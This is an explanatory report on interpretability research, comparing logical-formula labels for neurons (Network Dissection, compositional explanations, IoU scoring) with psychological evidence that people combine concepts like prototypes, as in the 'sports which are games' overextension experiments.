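# Do Neural Features Combine Like Logical Concepts or Like Human Prototypes?

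## What is a neural feature, and what would it mean for two of them to combine?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for. Interpretability researchers therefore study a network after training and try to describe in words what each part detects. The description is often a short formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for a unit in an image network.

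A label like that treats concepts as sets, which AND, OR and NOT combine in a fixed way. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s and found that people often violate it. For example, many will accept something as a "sport which is a game" yet deny that it is a sport. We need evidence to tell whether the parts of a network behave like the formula, like people, or like neither, and we need some vocabulary from each field to ask the question properly.

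### Neurons, directions and features

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Together, the activations of all the neurons in a layer mark a point in activation space, a term used in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). A layer of 1,000 neurons has an activation space of 1,000 dimensions.

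A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, which is a fixed mix of neurons, say two parts of neuron 5 to one part of neuron 9. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activations as a sum. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂ and have directions W₁ and W₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a term for each other feature present. Only the step from features to activations is a sum. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, and a network may need many layers to compute whether a picture contains a dog.

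There are two ways to test whether a concept has a direction in a model's activations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a language model partway through a sentence that begins "The keys on the table". One test is whether a weighted sum of the activations predicts that the subject is plural. The other is whether adding some vector to the activations makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. The two tests may yield different vectors, and relating them takes further mathematics.

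The word "feature" is less precise than the discussion so far suggests. Elhage and colleagues found no definition they were confident of. Their working definition was roughly a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, but they warned against settling on it too early. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Because the term is imprecise, so is any claim about how two features combine.

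Some neurons stand for one feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One possible reason is that the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, whose directions are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but anyone who knows the directions can read each feature without error. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes this point. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove that the network's features are messy.

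The other reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can then no longer all be at right angles, so they overlap. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are both present at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the second. A network can still work despite such errors as long as few features are present at once. The report later considers how much these errors harm logical labels.

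A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a penalty during training discourages it from using many directions at once. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, corresponds to one direction in the dictionary. People often find latents easier to understand than neurons, but Levine asks whether an SAE finds the features that the network uses or only imposes new coordinates that make the activations easier to describe. Mathematicians can prove recovery of the features when they occur in well-spread patterns, but the proofs do not carry over to real networks, where features co-occur. This is a problem for studying combination, which requires looking at the inputs where features co-occur. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also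 cautions that definitions of superposition take the feature directions as given, whereas in a trained network someone has to estimate them first.

In the linear picture, when an input has two features at once, their directions add. But addition alone is not AND. If a layer has just four directions, for red, blue, square and circle, and keeps no record of position, then an image of a red square next to a blue circle produces the same sum as an image of a blue square next to a red circle. Only the first image contains a red square. To detect red squares, a network needs something that responds to the pair, such as a later neuron that reads both directions, or a separate direction for red squares. The response to the pair, compared with the responses to its parts, is what might turn out to be logical or prototype-like.

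### Sets and prototypes

On the logical side, the important thing about a concept is its extension, the set of things it applies to. The extension of "red" is the set of all red things. AND takes the intersection of two extensions (whatever is in both), OR takes their union (whatever is in at least one), and NOT takes the complement of one (whatever is not in it). This is called Boolean composition, after the logician George Boole. It is strict because the original extensions alone must determine the new one. Given a list of the red pictures in a pile and a list of the square ones, someone could list the pictures that are both without knowing what either word meant.

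Philosophers often defend a weaker principle, compositionality, which Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, define as the claim that the parts of a complex expression and the way they are combined completely determine its meaning. If people judged red squares by averaging a score for redness and a score for squareness, their judgments would satisfy this principle, but the result would not be an intersection. Non-classical composition, meaning any departure from the Boolean kind, can therefore still follow a clear rule.

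Prototype theory starts from the observation that some members of a category seem better examples than others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that a member seems more prototypical the more attributes it shares with other members. A robin flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, and a penguin does none of these. On this view, a person's concept of a bird is a prototype, a summary of weighted characteristic attributes to which the person compares new cases. Hampton (2006), in *Concepts as Prototypes*, points out that such a summary differs from a best example because it can record that apples come in red, green, brown or yellow, while a single apple with all of those colours would be strange.

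Typicality is how good an example of a category something is, which is different from whether it belongs to the category. Robins and penguins are both fully birds, but a robin is a better example. Some categories also have graded membership, where things belong by degrees. For example, people are unsure, and disagree, about whether a carpet or a clock counts as furniture.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that typicality and membership must rest on different processes, since robins and penguins are equally birds but differ in typicality. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that this does not follow. A single scale of similarity to the prototype could produce both, if typicality keeps rising along the scale while membership climbs from 0 to 1 around a threshold and then stays there. A teacher can similarly use the same marks to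 rank students and to decide who passes. In support, Hampton uses judgments of 482 items in 17 categories, where the chance that people put an item in the category rises with its average typicality, roughly along the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. This shows that one scale can be enough to produce both, but not that only one scale is involved, and Hampton sets aside known cases in which typicality and categorization do not match.

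The distinction between belonging to a category and being typical of it is harder to maintain for a neuron. A neuron outputs only a number, so a researcher has to choose a threshold to decide which inputs belong. Above that threshold, the number may look like a measure of typicality, but it might just as well depend on how large the object is in the picture.

### Three questions that get confused

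Arguments about whether a network "uses logic" tend to treat three questions as one: whether its responses are graded, what rule it uses to combine them, and whether anything new appears in the combination. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others.

Gradedness is the easiest property to observe and the least informative. Hampton describes an experiment by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman in which people were willing to rate how typical various odd numbers were, although "odd number" has an exact definition and no borderline cases. Graded scores can also follow an orderly rule of combination. Fuzzy set theory, which allows degrees of membership, gives "A AND B" the lower of the degrees for A and B, so nothing can belong to the combination more than it belongs to either part. A neuron with activations of 0.4, 2.1 and 7.3 could be combining features by that rule, by exact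 intersection above some threshold, or in some other way.

Composition concerns how the response to the whole depends on the responses to the parts. It can depart from logic even without vague words or outside knowledge, as a small example from Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, shows. Suppose concept A has three attributes and concept B has three others, and anything with at least two of a concept's attributes belongs to it. The combined concept, "an A which is a B", pools the six attributes and requires any four. Something with all three A attributes and one B attribute then belongs to the combination, even though it has too few B attributes to be a B. This result is called overextension, and it happens here through compensation, in which a strong match to one concept makes up for a weak match to the other.

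An emergent attribute is one that a combination has but its parts lack. Hampton and Jönsson give the example of pet birds, which people judge to live in cages, though neither pets nor birds in general do. People seem to know this from pet shops and friends' homes, or to infer it from the fact that an uncaged bird would fly off. The pet birds may still be exactly the things that are both pets and birds. Emergent attributes therefore count against the idea that a combination simply inherits its attributes from its parts, but they are compatible with Boolean membership, where the combination's members are the intersection of the two sets.

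### Red squares and pet fish

The phrase "red square" seems clearly to combine its two concepts logically. Whether a thing is red has no bearing on whether it is square, and each word keeps its meaning next to the other. To find the red squares, one can check the colour and shape of each thing and keep those that are both red and square.

"Pet fish" looks different, because a guppy seems an excellent pet fish but doesn't much resemble either a typical pet, such as a dog or cat, or a typical fish, such as a cod or trout. This breaks the fuzzy-logic rule of taking the lower score, and would break any other rule that never scores a combination higher than its parts. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued from examples like this one that concepts cannot be prototypes, because thought has to build complex meanings out of simple ones and prototypes do not combine in the way this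 requires.

Hampton and Jönsson report that when Gert Storms and colleagues tested the guppy example, it did not show the guppy effect, though plenty of other examples do. Better evidence comes from *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory* (Smith and Osherson, 1982), which used 48 pictured objects and three groups of 20 people. One group rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective, another a noun, and the third the two together, all on a ten-point scale. For phrases like "brown apple", where fitting the adjective makes something a less typical example of the noun, pictures that fitted the phrase averaged 8.52 as examples of the phrase, compared with 6.93 for the adjective and 3.54 for the noun.

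In cases like a red apple, where adjective and noun agree, the parts scored 8.50 and 7.81 and the phrase scored 8.87. The effect is much smaller here, but the phrase still scored above the lower of its parts, and slightly above both. So phrases that seem to fit logic do so for membership, but their typicality can also break the fuzzy rule.

A guppy kept in a living-room tank is both a pet and a fish, so it belongs to the intersection of the two categories, as Boolean logic requires. The "pet fish" example is a problem for theories that calculate typicality by combining scores, but it is not evidence against Boolean membership. That evidence has to come from cases like those in which people judge something to be a "sport which is a game" but not a sport.

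### What would count as evidence

According to the logical account, if we set an activation threshold for each part and one for the whole, a neuron or latent for the whole should activate on exactly the inputs that activate both parts. This should hold for new inputs as well as old ones, and a very strong red should never make up for a shape that fails to count as square. Hampton and Jönsson draw the contrast as a graph with one concept on each axis. If concepts combine logically, the border of the combined category is an L-shaped line with a sharp corner, whereas prototypes give a sloping border because more of one quality can compensate for less of the other.

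Finding a logical formula that fits a feature is weak evidence that features combine logically, because a formula with enough terms can imitate a prototype. Hampton notes that a rule of similarity to a prototype corresponds to complicated Boolean expressions. For instance, "at least two of a, b and c" is the same rule as "(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)". Stronger evidence would be a short formula built from the concepts in the feature's label that still fits when the inputs change.

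Compensation and overextension would be evidence for the prototype account, and so would a response to the pair that ranks examples as people rank them for the phrase. But compensation alone is weak evidence, because simple addition can produce it. For example, a neuron might add a redness score and a squareness score, each between 0 and 1, and become active when the total exceeds 1.5. Given only clear cases, with scores of 0 or 1, it computes AND perfectly. But if a thing counts as red, or as square, when its score exceeds 0.7, a shape with redness 1 and squareness 0.6 activates the neuron although it is not square, and one that scores 0.72 on both fails to activate it although it is red and square. The same neuron looks logical or prototype-like depending on the pictures in the test, so a test without borderline cases cannot distinguish the two accounts. The neuron also has no prototype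 in the psychologists' sense, which is a summary of a category's characteristic attributes, because it only adds two numbers.

A network could also fit neither account. A neuron might respond to red squares and, for unrelated reasons, to car doors. Overlap between directions might make the network falsely detect a red square whenever some third feature is present. This would look like overextension in a table of results, but similarity to red squares would not be the cause. Or a network might learn a separate direction for pet fish from pictures of fish tanks, one that depends little on its directions for pets and for fish.

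## How does a logical formula describe a neuron, and how well does it fit?

A computer search produced the formula quoted earlier, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The program finds where in a large set of images a neuron responds strongly, then tries combinations of human-annotated concepts to see which best matches those places. How strongly such formulas support the idea that neurons combine concepts logically depends on what happens at each step of the search.

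### Labelling a neuron with a single concept

The search grew out of a simpler method that allowed only one concept per neuron. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied convolutional networks, image networks in which each neuron scans the whole picture and outputs a separate activation for each region. To find out what the neurons respond to, they built Broden, a dataset that merges five collections of annotated images and covers about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

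They then turned each neuron into a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each position in each image. They found the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, and wrote 1 wherever the activation passes it and 0 everywhere else. Each concept also has a mask, with a 1 for every pixel that carries its label. The score for a match between two masks is their intersection over union (IoU):

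IoU = (positions where both masks have a 1) ÷ (positions where at least one mask has a 1)

A score of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues labeled each neuron with the concept that had the highest IoU over the whole dataset, and counted the neuron as a detector if the score exceeded 0.04.

That is a low bar, since two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. But it is still far above chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of positions would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Even the units that Bau and colleagues showcase on their project's web page, for "dog", "train" and other concepts, have IoUs of only about 0.09 to 0.29. Scores fall well below 1 partly because of the activation threshold. If sky fills 5% of all positions, a neuron that is active at only 0.5% of positions can't score above 0.1 for "sky",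 even if all its activity falls on sky.

Two tests suggest that the labels still capture something real. In the first, human raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image network. Among the neurons in its fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, the raters judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The second test used a random rotation to replace each of that layer's 256 neurons with a blend of many, while keeping all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore fit human concepts much better than arbitrary directions in the same activation space do.

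The word "detector" overstates how reliably these units pick out objects, though. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity in AlexNet and found that the most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both. The same was true of units that earlier work had called object detectors in two other networks.

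### Building formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the score but allowed combinations of concepts. AND, OR and NOT work on masks position by position, so the mask for "water AND blue" has a 1 wherever the masks for "water" and "blue" both have a 1. The table below shows an example with six positions. The neuron and the concepts A, B and C come from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026), and the remaining rows combine these concepts.

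| Mask | Six positions | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | |
| A | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| B | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| A AND B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2/3 |
| A OR B | 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 2/6 |
| C AND NOT A | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1/3 |
| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 3/4 |

Concept A shares two positions with the neuron, and their masks together cover five, so its IoU is 2/5. Concept B also shares two positions with the neuron, but their masks together cover only four, so its IoU is 2/4. A has false alarms at positions five and six, and B has one at position four. "A AND B" removes all three because the concepts share no false alarms, and it keeps the two hits, so the IoU rises to 2/3. "A OR B" keeps every false alarm and gains no hits, so it scores worse than either concept alone.

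Real data allow too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts for their image network, which allow roughly 12 billion formulas with just three concepts. They used beam search, which starts from the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, extends each with other concepts by AND, OR or AND NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas. It keeps extending and selecting formulas in this way up to a maximum length.

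Such a search can miss better formulas. If it kept only one candidate at each step instead of ten, it would start from B in the example, move on to "A AND B" and stop, because adding C in any way lowers the score. "(C AND NOT A) OR B" scores 3/4, but the search would have to build it from "C AND NOT A", which scores only 1/3 and would already have been discarded.

### What Mu and Andreas found

Mu and Andreas searched for formulas to describe the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to classify scenes. The best single-concept labels had a mean IoU of 0.059. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the mean to 0.099, an increase of 68%. If the two masks being compared were the same size, they would share about 18% of their area instead of about 11%.

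Longer formulas sometimes suggested a different interpretation of a neuron. One neuron had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, covered pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields and railings. Longer formulas also distinguished neurons that shared a single label. Fifteen neurons were labeled "pool table" and 12 were labeled "house", but no two neurons had the same formula of length ten.

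To see whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. In 50 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words were related in meaning, as in a list of bathroom fittings. In another 28, the words had little to do with each other, but the things they named looked alike. Only the remaining ten had the form "X AND NOT Y", like the neuron for water that is not blue. Judging by the published examples, the other formulas are mainly lists of alternatives joined by OR, so this evidence is much more about OR than about combinations like "red square" or "pet fish".

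They also studied a network for natural language inference, which takes a pair of sentences as input and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Here a neuron counts as active whenever its activation is above zero, and the concepts are mostly words, parts of speech and the degree of word overlap between the sentences. Many neurons followed crude shortcuts. One responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and the network treated this pattern as a sign of contradiction.

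For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured how often the network was right on the inputs that activated that neuron. In the image network, this accuracy was higher for neurons whose formulas fitted better (r = 0.31), but in the language network it was lower (r = −0.60). Their explanation is that simple rules about words are too shallow for the language task, so a neuron that such rules describe well is probably relying on a spurious pattern. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that a neuron is useful, and its meaning depends on which concepts were available to the search.

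Finally, they used the formulas to design inputs that would fool the networks. The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", and so did the predictions of several other networks. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though the other networks didn't make this mistake. For the language network, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the network wrongly classified it as contradicting a sentence about three women preparing a meal.

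These "copy-paste" examples go beyond matching masks because they change an input and record what happens, but there are few of them. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), found the examples tantalising but complained that there were no large-scale measurements. In an appendix, Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo example worked quite reliably, but a similar one with a fire escape was less reliable.

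### Better searches and larger vocabularies

Beam search might miss the best formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) built a search that guarantees the best IoU among short formulas that use each concept at most once and add concepts one at a time. They tested it with Broden, where many concepts overlap. Beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, another image network. But the optimal formulas fit only slightly better. For the ResNet neurons where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

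These small differences can still change the logic. For one neuron, beam search gave "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Only the first formula requires a sink to be white to activate the neuron. In another case, the two formulas had the same score. Beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such examples to test this. The optimal search applied the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset.

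A second worry is that the formulas can only use concepts from a fixed list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human annotations with masks from a model that can mark any object a user names. For the highest activations of the ResNet-18 neurons, the new formulas had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas from human annotations. The 100 participants in a study rated the two kinds of formula equally well aligned with the images, and the new ones slightly more precise. Yet for these activations, the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but others involved objects or patterns missing from the list.

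The choice of images matters just as much. La Rosa and Gilpin used a general set of scenes to examine a network that classifies bird species, and some neurons received labels such as "pool table", which had an IoU of 0.328. That IoU is more than three times the mean that Mu and Andreas reported for their ten-concept formulas, but pool tables are irrelevant to the network's task and don't appear in the bird photographs it learned from. A strong fit on one set of images can therefore be an accident of testing the network on things that were absent from its training images.

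Another way to check a label is to generate pictures of what it describes. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave each label to an image generator and compared the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on ordinary ones. One of their scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary one, so random labels should score about 0.5. For output neurons, whose function is known, the correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99.

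Kopf and colleagues used this to compare three labelling methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. On a ResNet-50, INVERT, which picks the label that best separates high from low activations, scored 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model that matches images with text, scored 0.95. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored 0.44 and often produced vague phrases such as "white areas". The comparison does not test logical composition, because they limited INVERT to single concepts, although it can build formulas, and did not test the method of Mu and Andreas.

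The CoSy scores also do not reliably penalize labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it, so the label "black cat" will score well. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 scores for such biases. They took correct concepts and either randomly deleted half of the labels or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU and four other scores did, but the two used in CoSy did not fall reliably when labels were deleted. IoU is therefore a sensible way to compare a neuron's mask with a concept's extension. It is harder to get from that comparison to a claim about how the neuron combines concepts.

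### Why a good fit does not prove Boolean composition

The search can only return a Boolean formula, because it turns both the neuron's activations and the concepts into ones and zeros before comparing them. The threshold can even determine whether the formula uses AND or OR. The neuron described earlier adds a redness score and a squareness score. On clear cases, it computes "red AND square" with a threshold of 1.5 and "red OR square" with a threshold of 0.5.

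Network Dissection sets the threshold so that the top 0.5% of positions count as active, which makes the threshold depend on the data. If red squares fill 0.5% of the positions, this additive neuron looks like a perfect AND. If red squares are much rarer, most of the active positions will be only red or only square, and OR may fit better. A researcher could therefore get different formulas for the same neuron by changing the mix of pictures.

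The concept masks also hide departures from logic. An annotator either labels something as a square or doesn't, so the data doesn't record the borderline shapes that could reveal compensation. If such a shape activates the neuron, the search treats it as an ordinary false alarm. Mu and Andreas suggest that the behaviour their formulas leave unexplained could come from noise, neuron errors, or concepts missing from Broden. Compensation would produce the same kind of mismatch, and a single IoU doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

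Ignoring activations below the threshold also leaves out most of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's performance changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for only about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, addressed this problem by searching for separate formulas for lower ranges of activation. However, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that some of the resulting labels also appear in untrained networks.

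Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. They describe one neuron partly as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and predict its activation from how likely each concept is to be present in an image. In such a sum, a high probability of one concept can make up for a low probability of another. On ResNet-50, the better version of the method reached a correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations, compared with 0.12 for the single labels of Network Dissection.

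Oikarinen and Weng's work shows that a rule that isn't Boolean can fit the same neurons reasonably well. It doesn't show that neurons add concepts rather than combining them logically, because Boolean formulas were not put through the same test, and the sums had the advantage of using several concepts instead of one. A correlation of 0.38 also accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the fit falls short largely because many neurons have no simple description.

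Another problem is that longer formulas fit better by construction. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, point out that IoU is used both to find the formulas and to evaluate them. In ResNet-18, formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single labels for 99.8% of neurons. Makinwa and colleagues proposed another measure, the share of images containing the labelled thing in which the neuron responds to it. On that measure, the formulas scored higher than single labels for only 43% of neurons. This measure may underrate formulas, since a narrow label can score well while leaving out most of what activates the neuron. Still, the result makes the improvement in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 weak evidence for logical structure.

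A formula can gain an extra concept even if the neuron rarely responds to that concept. Suppose the formula so far shares *I* positions with the neuron and their union has *U* positions. Adding "OR Y" brings in new positions, and the neuron is active at *a* of them and inactive at *b*. The IoU changes from *I*/*U* to (*I* + *a*)/(*U* + *b*), which is higher whenever *a*/*b* is greater than *I*/*U*. At an IoU of 0.059, the neuron has to be active at only about one in 18 of the positions that Y adds. This is well above the neuron's overall activation rate of one in 200, so the association is probably real. But taken literally, "X OR Y" means that every Y activates the neuron, whereas the search may accept it when 17 out of 18 new Y positions do not.

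A formula of unlimited length can separate any two positions whose annotations differ. In the table above, "(A AND B) OR (C AND NOT A)" matches the neuron perfectly, with an IoU of 1, and would do so no matter what process produced those six ones and zeros. Mu and Andreas prevent such extremes by limiting formulas to ten concepts. Even so, it would be fairer to test each formula on new images, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation on separate data from the data used to produce it.

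Missing labels can also make a neuron appear to follow logic. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. With such a label, one concept might have been enough to describe the neuron, without any logic. La Rosa and Gilpin found a similar case with their open vocabulary. A neuron was first given a string of labels such as "trade name" and "brand". After they added concepts for shop windows, the new concepts entered the formula and its IoU rose.

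The search can therefore produce a list of alternatives for different reasons. The neuron may respond to one property that has no name in the dataset, it may be polysemantic, or it may respond to anything similar enough to a prototype. For example, a neuron that compared each picture with a summary of a typical sports ground would be active for tennis courts, baseball fields and pitches, and the search would give it a formula much like the "bullring" neuron's. Mu and Andreas had to separate meaningful from polysemantic neurons by eye because the formulas alone were not enough to tell them apart.

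Conjunctions would be more informative, but the data restricts them. In some datasets no pixel has more than one label, so "A AND B" matches nothing and the search never selects it. La Rosa and Gilpin used two such datasets, one with 847 concepts. Broden allows overlaps, but mostly between a colour and an object, a part and its whole, or an object and a scene. The search can therefore find "white AND table", where Boolean composition is least controversial. But Broden has few overlaps between two everyday categories, such as sports that are also games, where people's judgments depart from logic.

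### From describing inputs to explaining the network

Even a perfect formula would only relate the neuron's activity to human annotations. It would not show that the network has separate features for water and blue and combines them with AND NOT. The neuron might instead respond to a single feature for murky, greenish water, which occurs where annotators marked water or rivers and the pixels were not blue. The formula would then contain three concepts that the network had not combined.

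Mu and Andreas examined only the last hidden layers of their networks, and they list how concepts form and combine between layers as an open question. They warn against treating a formula as causal proof that the network encodes a concept, or the lack of a formula as proof that it doesn't. Analyzing one neuron at a time will also miss any concept that the network spreads over many neurons.

The copy-paste examples are Mu and Andreas's best causal evidence, but they only measure the network's predictions. Turning the water blue changes many neurons at once, so the change in the prediction doesn't show how much of the effect went through the neuron with the formula. Several networks whose neurons the search had never examined also switched to "grotto". Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the networks had learned the same bias from their training data, which could be true whether or not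 any single neuron computes "water AND NOT blue". Testing whether a neuron computes this would require varying the colour of the water gradually, recording the neuron's activation, and repeating the same colour changes in pictures without water.

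## How do people judge membership in combined concepts?

To test whether a neuron computes AND, a researcher would need its responses to the parts and the whole on the same inputs, including borderline ones. Psychologists have run the equivalent test on people by asking whether something is an A, whether it is a B, and whether it is "an A which is a B", then checking whether the third answer follows from the other two.

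### Sports which are games

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 1988. According to a later description by its author, the psychologist James Hampton, 36 people judged whether each of 43 recreational activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Hampton had chosen the activities so that some were both, some only sports, some only games and some neither. In a second session, the same people judged the activities again, but the category was now "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Hampton gives the interval between sessions as four weeks in this description, but as one week in *Conceptual Combination* (1997).

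In the second session, people accepted into the combined category 25% of the activities they had judged to be games but not sports, and 54% of those they had judged to be sports but not games. If they had combined the categories by AND, they would have accepted only activities they had called both. Many people, for example, called chess a game, said it was not a sport, and then accepted it as a "game which is a sport". This error is called overextension. People made the opposite error, underextension, when they rejected from the combination an activity they had called both a sport and a game, but they did this with only 11% of such activities. Six other pairs of categories, including pets and birds, and buildings and dwellings, also produced overextension.

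### Could the effect be an artefact?

People change their minds about borderline cases, so some inconsistency between the two sessions is inevitable. But Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, proved that changes of mind alone should produce as many underextensions as overextensions. Suppose people say yes to both categories in 25 out of 100 judgments, and would do so at the same rate if asked later. If five of the original 25 drop out, five others must replace them. For someone who combines by AND, the five that drop out look like underextensions and the five that replace them look like overextensions. If Hampton's four kinds of activity had been equally common, his percentages would mean about seven overextensions for every underextension.

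Chater and colleagues also objected to the rating scale. Hampton's participants rated each item from −3 to +3, with the sign showing whether it belonged to the category and the size showing how typical a member was or how unrelated a non-member was. On this scale every member has to score higher than every non-member. Someone might think that a tomato is a fruit but is more like a typical vegetable than a yam is, even though the yam is a vegetable. They couldn't record that opinion on this scale, so it may lead people to judge membership by similarity.

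Another possible problem was that people lacked suitable answers to choose from. A person who rejects chess as a "sport which is a game" has no way to show that it comes closer than watching television does. Chater and colleagues ran versions of the experiment that removed these problems one at a time, with a week between sessions. A control group judged only the single categories in both sessions, and the researchers combined their second set of answers with AND. Each group had eight people, who judged 16 items for each of six pairs of categories. The percentages below are shares of all judgments.

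| Second session | Overextensions | Underextensions |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations, on Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Combinations, yes or no only | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Combinations, with extra answers such as "just a game" | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Single categories again (control) | 5.4% | 4.2% |

Overextension persisted through every change, but it was smaller without the scale. The control group, which didn't combine anything, still produced nearly half as many overextensions as the yes-or-no group, so the raw figures exaggerate the effect. The imbalance between overextensions and underextensions is better evidence. The yes-or-no group produced almost four times as many overextensions as underextensions, while the two were close to equal in the control group, as the proof predicts. These estimates are rough because each group had only eight people.

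Asking the same people about both single categories can also produce an apparent overextension. Someone who has just called an activity a game may be reluctant to call it a sport as well, and that reluctance would disappear in the second session. Chater and colleagues checked for this effect. In their first experiment, people said yes to 58.6% of items when a category came first and 54.2% when it came second, but they found no reliable difference in the later experiments.

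In *Conceptual Combination*, Hampton avoided the difficulty by giving each judgment to different people. He divided 120 students at Stanford into six groups of 20. For example, one group judged whether 20 items were tools, another whether they were weapons, and others whether they were "tools which are also weapons". If 60% of people consider something a tool, no more than 60% can consistently consider it a tool which is also a weapon. The share who accept the combination should therefore never exceed the share who accept either part.

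It exceeded that limit for 29% of the items. With only 20 people in each group, some items would exceed the limit by chance, so this figure means little by itself. Chance is a less likely explanation for the average, which was about 10 percentage points above the limit.

### Letters and faces

All of these experiments used words, and a word like "chess" covers many different occasions. People may think of a tournament when judging whether chess is a sport, and of a casual match between friends when judging whether it is a game. To rule out such shifts, *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories* (Hampton, 1996) used individual pictures. This study is also the closest human counterpart to the tests of image networks, because people had to combine properties they could see.

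One set of pictures showed a crossbar and two side bars. With the side bars upright, the shape was an H, and Hampton tilted them in steps until they met at the top and made an A. He independently varied the colour from blue to green. The other set showed cartoon faces ranging from happy to sad and from intelligent-looking to stupid-looking. Each set had 29 pictures, many of them near a boundary between categories. In the first experiment, 48 students judged each property alone and then a combination, such as "blue A" or "happy and intelligent".

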